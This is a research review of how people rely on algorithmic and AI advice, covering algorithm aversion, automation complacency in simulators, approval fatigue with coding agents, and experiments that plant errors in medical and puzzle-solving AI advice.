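### Why aversion appears in some experiments and not others

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen the model make mistakes. Participants who hadn't seen it perform either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, so their participants resembled those who hadn't seen the model perform. Logg and colleagues also complain that other researchers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

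People may reject an algorithm without having seen it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants first chose whether to use a model before seeing any forecasts, though they knew its average error. Fewer than half chose to use it when they couldn't change its output. Seeing errors doesn't always cause aversion, either. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer the arguments of an "expert system" after seeing it err.

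People also choose an algorithm more readily over someone else's forecast than over their own. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without performance information and let participants base their bonus on an algorithm's forecast or a human's. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of participants when the alternative was another participant's forecast, but by only 66% when it was their own. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated their own forecasts above a stranger's.

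Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect when they paid some participants a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others only for forecasts within five. Participants with the easier target were more confident in themselves, though not in the model, and fewer of them chose the model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who studied people checking facts with AI predictions, also attribute under-reliance more to overconfidence in one's own information than to distrust of the AI. An employer who advertises the AI's accuracy may therefore be addressing the smaller cause of under-reliance.

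The evidence on the type of task is less consistent. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research showing that people hesitate to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. Other studies found that people trusted friends more than recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Yet Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction, which also concern taste. Their participants, however, were predicting what other people would like, not choosing for themselves. A friend may know things about a person that the software has no data on, so preferring the friend's recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake.

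Experts relied less on advice than other people did in the one experiment here that included professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online participants. Both groups guessed a person's weight and estimated the probability of three events, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the EU by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, so they seem more confident in themselves than particularly averse to algorithms.

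When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. This result comes from only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack when the sanctions did happen. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so the groups differed in more than expertise.

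### Knowing when to depart from the algorithm

Participants in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had little information to add by adjusting its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits on adjustments may backfire where forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop manager who knows about a festival may need to raise a sales forecast by 40%, which a 2% limit would prevent.

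In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested their hypothesis that people give an algorithm nearly the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and had access to an algorithm's predictions. The experiment confirmed the hypothesis, and the habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61%.

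A simple calculation shows why the habit is costly and why people might not notice. Suppose the algorithm would be exactly right if it had the manager's private information. Let *P* be the average squared effect of that information on sales, and *E* the average squared random error in the manager's own forecast. If the two are unrelated and the manager always gives the algorithm a weight of *w*, the average squared error is:

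*w*²*P* + (1 − *w*)²*E*

If the private information and the manager's random errors each typically amount to 20 umbrellas, *P* and *E* are both 400. Always following the algorithm (*w* = 1) or always ignoring it (*w* = 0) gives a squared error of 400, or a typical miss of 20 umbrellas. Averaging the two forecasts (*w* = 0.5) gives 200, or a typical miss of about 14. Averaging is more accurate than either forecast alone, but it halves the useful correction for the festival along with the manager's random errors. In this idealised case, a manager who started from the algorithm's figure and added only the effect of the festival would make no error.

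Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, telling people which information the algorithm used without explaining how it worked, reduced prediction error by 25%. Someone who knows that festivals aren't in the data, for example, can tell when it is worth departing from the algorithm's prediction. The second steered people away from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from it. This reduced error by 34%. The second remedy resembles the proposal in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* to ask people for an adjustment instead of a forecast, except that the person still makes the final prediction.

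Telling people what the algorithm leaves out helps those who have something to add to its forecast, but they need enough freedom to adjust it. Limits on adjustment instead protect a good forecast from people who have nothing to add.

### Language models as advisers

The older experiments used statistical models that produced a number, while a chatbot can also give arguments for its answer. Many users have already seen chatbots make mistakes, and in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became averse to using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

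Even so, people take advice from chatbots. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT could sway people on moral questions even when it gave no reasons. The paper describes earlier research as mixed, with some experiments finding aversion to artificial advisers, some finding appreciation, and some finding neither. Experiments with planted errors show that people also follow chatbots' wrong advice.

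These results don't settle whether aversion to algorithms has disappeared, because people who follow a chatbot might have followed a person giving the same advice even more readily. Testing that requires presenting identical advice under different labels, as Logg and colleagues did. Moral questions also have no agreed correct answers, so an experiment can measure how far advice moves people without showing whether they relied on it too much. Under-reliance does persist, since participants in the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode about 28% of the AI's correct advice. They may have trusted themselves too much, whatever they thought of the AI.

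### What paid tasks can show about work

Tasks like these are good at isolating causes because researchers know the right answers, assign people to conditions at random and can change a single word in an adviser's description. Researchers also pay bonuses for accuracy, so participants lose money when they reject the better forecast.

Participants lost little money by departing from the model's forecasts. In the first MBA experiment, relying on oneself instead of the model cost an average of 40 cents. In the third experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, first-round bonuses averaged 19 cents for people bound by the model's forecasts and 18 cents for those who could adjust them freely. No participant had to explain a mistake to a patient or a manager, so the experiments provide little evidence about the fear of blame.

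Most participants were also new to the task and had no job to protect. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and they suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm could replace. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments, but field experiments have since found aversion among sales staff.

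Feedback can also be slower or absent at work. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the correct answer moments after each practice forecast. A recruiter who follows software and rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have performed, and some financial or political forecasts take years to test. People in such jobs may rarely see the algorithm err, which removes one cause of aversion but also the evidence they would need to notice bad advice.

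## Simulator and monitoring experiments on automation complacency

Participants in the forecasting experiments weighed an algorithm's answer against their own, one case at a time. Pilots and plant operators often instead supervise a machine that runs the process or monitors the instruments. The machine is nearly always correct, and they have to notice the rare occasion when it fails. Psychologists and engineers were studying how badly people do this decades before AI advice became common, mostly with flight simulators.

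### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill, a problem that researchers have since looked for among endoscopists who work with AI. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, and they have no time to get a feel for the process first. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this.

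Bainbridge cited research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

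A company lets a computer make decisions because it makes them better or faster than the operator, but then asks the operator to check them. The operator can judge whether a result looks acceptable but can't follow the calculation as it happens. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get almost no practice on the job.

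Operators can also rely on automation too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly what is meant by over-reliance and under-reliance. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which are more common when designers don't account for how rare the event is. As with the disease that affects one patient in 1,000, most warnings of a rare fault can be false even when the alarm is very accurate. Operators who start to ignore the alarm are responding to its past false warnings.

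### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Participants supervised an automated system during a simulated flight. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures.

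This happened only when participants had other tasks to do while monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Boredom therefore can't be the whole explanation, since people with nothing else to do should be the most bored. The other tasks seem to have drawn attention away from a system that had recently been working well.

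Bainbridge had already called it a mistake for designers to make automation fail now and then to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed results from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. The map and gauge tasks required 100 responses in all.

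Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce an event on six occasions and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned students that the aid was imperfect and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked these instruments could have got everything right.

| What the aid did | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
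|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting the other results from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, because the aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong.

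By these figures, the aid added 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled correctly and reduced them by 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would do more harm than good once it was wrong on more than about one event in five. In practice they would probably trust a worse aid less. The estimate also treats all errors as equally serious, which would be unreasonable in a cockpit, where an event the aid fails to announce might be an engine fire.

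On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So people can follow an aid too readily even while they underrate it. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who said it let them "off-load responsibility" obeyed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). These correlations don't show whether students' views of the aid affected how they used it or the reverse, since a student who had been checking the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

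### Partners, warnings and accountability

Another experiment described by Skitka tested whether a second person would help. The 144 students flew similar flights alone or in pairs. The co-pilots helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Training also varied, with some crews learning that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some learning about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

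Neither a partner nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. Crews whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for crews with the usual training and 3.3 for crews taught that they must check. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives crews something to check, but they can notice an unannounced event only if they are already looking.

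Holding people accountable can reduce automation bias, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding staff accountable only for speed would give them a reason to follow the aid's advice immediately.

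Results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The experimenters' intervention may also have added little because professional pilots already feel highly accountable.

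### Attention and the amount of automation

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process. When people have several things to do, they move attention away from whatever the automation is handling. If the automation fails silently, they miss the failure. If it gives a wrong instruction, they follow it without properly taking in contradictory information. The review found these errors among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent them.

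This account explains why people in the 1993 experiment detected failures so well when they had only one task, and why telling students to check the aid had so little effect, since an instruction doesn't increase anyone's capacity for attention. It is less clear why explaining the two kinds of error reduced obedience to wrong instructions. People may have obeyed partly because they believed the aid was more accurate than they were, and training can change that belief.

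How much attention people withdraw may depend on how much the automation does. Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while it worked but made performance worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. For the students in the simulator, an aid that highlights a gauge in the red zone would still leave them to work out the response, while one that tells them which button to press would choose it for them.

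### When it is rational to check less

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than the best possible strategy would require. On their view, a person who checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one may be using time sensibly, because checking takes effort away from other work and most checks of a reliable system find nothing.

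A simple model shows what that strategy could look like. Suppose each look at a gauge costs the operator *c* in neglected work, faults occur *r* times a minute on average, and each fault does harm *k* per minute until the operator sees it. An operator who looks every *t* minutes will find a fault after *t* ÷ 2 minutes on average, so the cost per minute is:

*c* ÷ *t* + *rkt* ÷ 2

The total loss is lowest when *t* = √(2*c* ÷ *rk*). If each check takes effort equal to 1 unit of harm, an unnoticed fault does 2 units of harm per minute, and faults occur once every 100 minutes, the operator should check every 10 minutes. If faults occur once every 400 minutes, the operator should check every 20. If a researcher counts a fault as missed when the operator hasn't noticed it within five minutes, the first operator will miss half the faults and the second will miss three quarters, even though both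 are checking at the best rate.

A researcher could therefore test for complacency by telling participants the costs and the fault rate, recording how often they look with an eye tracker, and comparing this with the best rate. Participants are complacent if they look less often than that, regardless of how many faults they miss.

The 1993 results fit this explanation as well as they fit the attention account. When monitoring is the only task, people give up almost nothing by looking, so they should look constantly. When reliability varies, a person who has just seen several failures has good reason to expect more and check more often.

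The 1999 experiment gives some evidence against the idea that students with the aid sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task. If they had, their joystick performance should have improved, but it was not significantly better than that of students without the aid, and both groups reported the same effort. Joystick performance varied a great deal between students, though, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

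The dispute affects what an employer should do. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so lead to the wrong remedy. Training might help people who trust the automation too much, but it won't help those who already check as often as their workload allows. They need fewer other tasks or a clearer display.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The simulator experiments test whether people monitor a machine. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people also do less of their own work when an AI's advice is better, as the theory of effort crowd-out predicts. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, based on the applicants' mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the correct assessments were known.

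The recruiters worked without AI on the first four applications. On the next eight, those assigned an AI received its recommendations, and everyone learned whether each decision was correct. Dell'Acqua based the main results on the last 32 applications and excluded 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 that increased with the accuracy of their decisions.

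| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that employers may get better decisions from a less accurate AI. The evidence for this is weak. The one-point gap between recruiters with the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% AI scored 7.37 and those with the 85% AI scored 7.16, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

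The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the difference doesn't show that good AI made recruiters lazy. Those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were trying to work out when it was wrong. Recruiters in all the groups clicked to reveal more of an application about equally often, which was Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

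Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also differed in wording. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the percentages could have changed the recruiters' behaviour.

Collins's larger objection is that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed its advice. They lost more than ten percentage points by departing from it. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode it in about 15% of cases. With the perfect AI, accuracy rose by 16.8 points among less experienced recruiters but by only 10.9 among experienced ones, who were more inclined to trust their own judgement. On this task, under-reliance was a greater risk to accuracy than inattention.

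### Approving the actions of coding agents

Many programmers now supervise coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and that this led to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

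Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users rejected 3% of the agent's requests to take a single action, but 39% of its plans for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show complacency, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Plans also give people more to disagree with, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a small change. To find out whether users are paying attention, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 people, described in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), participants stopped a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early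 in a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why about five in six people let the command through near the start.

According to a summary by jc-aiwiki of research that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every step to intervening when something looked wrong, which is roughly what the argument for rational checking supports.

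There are other explanations. An agent that works longer without asking gives its user more to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are probably those who trusted it more to begin with. And a count of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the agent when it was making a mistake or doing something harmless.

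## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by planting errors. They choose cases with known answers, supply wrong AI advice on some of them, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command worked similarly, and other researchers have run such experiments with doctors and the general public.

### What planted errors can measure

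Planting errors makes a rare event common enough to study. If software is wrong on 2% of scans, a radiologist has to read about 600 scans to come across 12 errors. A researcher who plants errors can include 12 in a single session.

The drawback is that total harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose wrong advice lowers a radiologist's accuracy by 30 percentage points on the scans it affects. The radiologist's overall accuracy then falls by 15 points in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but by only 0.6 points in a hospital where 2% of it is wrong. The experiment may give a good estimate of the harm per error, but its overall score is a poor guide to the total harm in the hospital.

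The harm per error may also differ outside the laboratory. Participants who know that the AI makes mistakes, or guess that the experiment is about its mistakes, may check its advice more carefully than they would at work. Frequent errors also make people more careful, since someone who has just caught one will look for the next. Both effects would lead an experiment to understate how often people miss real errors. But real errors may fall mostly on hard cases, which people might have got wrong anyway. Experiments that plant errors in easy cases could therefore overstate the harm, because they can mislead people who would have judged correctly on their own.

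The difference in performance between cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. To measure the harm alone, researchers need results from people working on the same cases without advice, or an answer from each participant before they see the advice.

### Mammogram readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each scan, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

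| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists does not measure the harm from wrong advice alone, because the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. If these radiologists would have rated half of the scans correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right advice raised it by 30. The 12 scans may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

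With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% correct over the 40 scans. If they behaved the same way with software that was wrong 5% of the time, they would average about 77%.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did include reading without AI. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the results, which appeared in July 2026. The readers assessed the scans alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the final set of 60 cases, the tool had missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms.

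On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Readers did better with the tool on cases where it gave a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it.

One possible reason that a false alarm helped is that the tool displayed a score from 0 to 100 with each mark, and marked any region that scored 10 or more. It made three marks on one healthy woman's scan, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged that scan when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them that the scan was normal.

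Eye tracking gives limited support to the idea that readers stopped searching. On the scans with missed cancers, readers with the tool made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences were statistically significant but small. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

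### Pathologists

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. For one kind of sequencing, the threshold is 25%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all qualified pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The participants first made the estimates alone, then made them again after a two-week break with an AI's estimate in view.

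The researchers used a working AI's own errors, which are more realistic than planted ones. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, since many came from different collections than the images used to train it. These errors were still much more frequent than a hospital would want.

The AI made estimates more accurate on average. The typical estimate was 13.6 percentage points from the truth without AI and 11.7 with it. Under a ten-second time limit, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2. But participants followed the AI from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 assessments made with it (7%), and from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29.

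Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. Nobody in the experiment made a second estimate without the AI's advice.

Seven per cent seems low compared with other results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues manipulated the AI's advice. Radiologists who read the images first and then saw the advice changed a correct reading to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 manipulated cases (33.9%).

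The two percentages measure different things. Pesapane and colleagues divided by the number of cases with wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist was wrong from the start. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6 to 11% that an earlier review reported for other medical fields. But a rate calculated this way rises with the AI's error rate, so similar figures don't show that doctors in those fields were equally easy to mislead.

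### Doctors advised by a chatbot

Doctors trained in the weaknesses of language models can still be misled by them. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a model from 2024) as well as the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

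Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to then scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by an average of 14.0 points across all six cases. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without errors, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

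Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT and had received the training. The results therefore show that faulty advice is worse than faultless advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice or whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way of warning physicians. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers derived the rating and the traffic light by averaging the output of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6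 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Planted errors may make this remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers made up the errors, so the three models were not especially likely to share them and could often detect them. When a language model errs in ordinary use, other models may make the same mistake, and the light may be green despite the error.

### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

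Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

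In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About two thirds of the people could ask ChatGPT for help on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation.

Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

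The 79.8% figure makes the harm look greater than it was, because ChatGPT's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, or about three in ten of the answers people would have got right alone.

Access to a right answer raised accuracy by 25.2 points. If the AI is wrong on a share *q* of the puzzles, the average change in accuracy is:

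25.2 × (1 − *q*) − 14.3 × *q*

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | +23.2 points |
| 20% | +17.3 points |
| 50% | +5.5 points |
| 64% | about 0 |
| 80% | −6.4 points |

Even an AI that was wrong half the time improved people's average score. In the 1999 flight simulator experiment, the aid would have become harmful if it had been wrong on more than about one event in five. The students did well without it, so they had less to gain. Both calculations assume that people would treat a worse AI the same way.

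Access to AI raised confidence more than it raised accuracy. Participants' average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it. Those with AI were right on about 51% of puzzles, if the results for right and wrong advice are weighted equally. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

It is harder to say whether these participants had surrendered, because someone who checks the AI's explanation and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it without thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best choice. Hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's errors in the experiment, so participants could not have known in advance how unreliable it would be.

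### Failing to use right advice

Participants in these experiments also missed out on help. On the puzzles where ChatGPT had the right answer, they scored 71%, but would have scored 100% if they had asked every time and copied the reply. They asked for the right answer and then rejected it on only about 4% of these puzzles, so most of their other errors came on puzzles where they never asked. An optional chatbot can't correct someone who is confident in the tempting answer and sees no need for help.

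Rosbach and colleagues observed that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept the AI's estimate when it contradicted their first assessment, whether the estimate was right or wrong.

### Money, pressure and trust

Paying people for accuracy might make them more careful. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

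| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People given the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as those without them, and followed right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that the bonus and feedback reduced surrender without eliminating it.

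However, wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level by more in the group with a bonus (18.7 percentage points) than in the group without one (11.7 points). In each group, the drop was a little under three in ten of the answers people would have got right alone. The bonus and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general, which makes wrong answers easier to spot. Each participant did only one puzzle without AI, so the unaided figures are less precise than the others. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

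Financial incentives had less effect in *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. One group received fixed pay. The other started with a potential bonus and lost part of it for each mistake. Each mistake cost them 80 cents of a $2 bonus on the high-stakes half of their reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus on the other half.

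Compared with fixed pay, high stakes made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but no better at resisting it when it was wrong. People with low stakes were worse at resisting wrong advice than people on fixed pay. All the effects were very small. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus.

The choice of reviews helps to explain why accuracy hardly changed. The AI was 86% accurate on its full test set, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Following such an AI more often can't raise accuracy unless people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and these participants did no better than chance. Incentives probably help only where effort can uncover the error. Trying harder can solve the bat-and-ball problem, but it doesn't reveal whether a stranger really stayed at a hotel. Participants also got no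 feedback to learn from.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without AI and from 51.9% to 38.9% with AI available. Participants with the limit followed 67.4% of the AI's right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones, compared with 80.3% and 74.6% for those with unlimited time. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

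The pathologists likewise abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without a time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. When they did so under the limit, their final estimates were an average of 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. They also moved further towards the AI's estimate in general, averaging 0.54 with the limit and 0.48 without on a version of the weight on advice that always lies between 0 and 1. The comparison of errors rests on only 19 cases in each condition, and a countdown for each image poorly reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

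People who trust AI more are easier to mislead. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average on a short reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds of doing so. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported low trust because they had just caught the AI making a mistake. More trusting participants also consulted the AI more often, which helped them whenever it was right.

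### Experience

Experienced professionals resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones in all three medical experiments that compared them. Very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues rated more than twice as many scans correctly as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, among radiologists who saw manipulated advice from the start, those with little experience followed it in 41.7% of cases and those with the most in 30.0%, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The pathologists gave the AI's advice about 0.06 less weight with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years to over 15.

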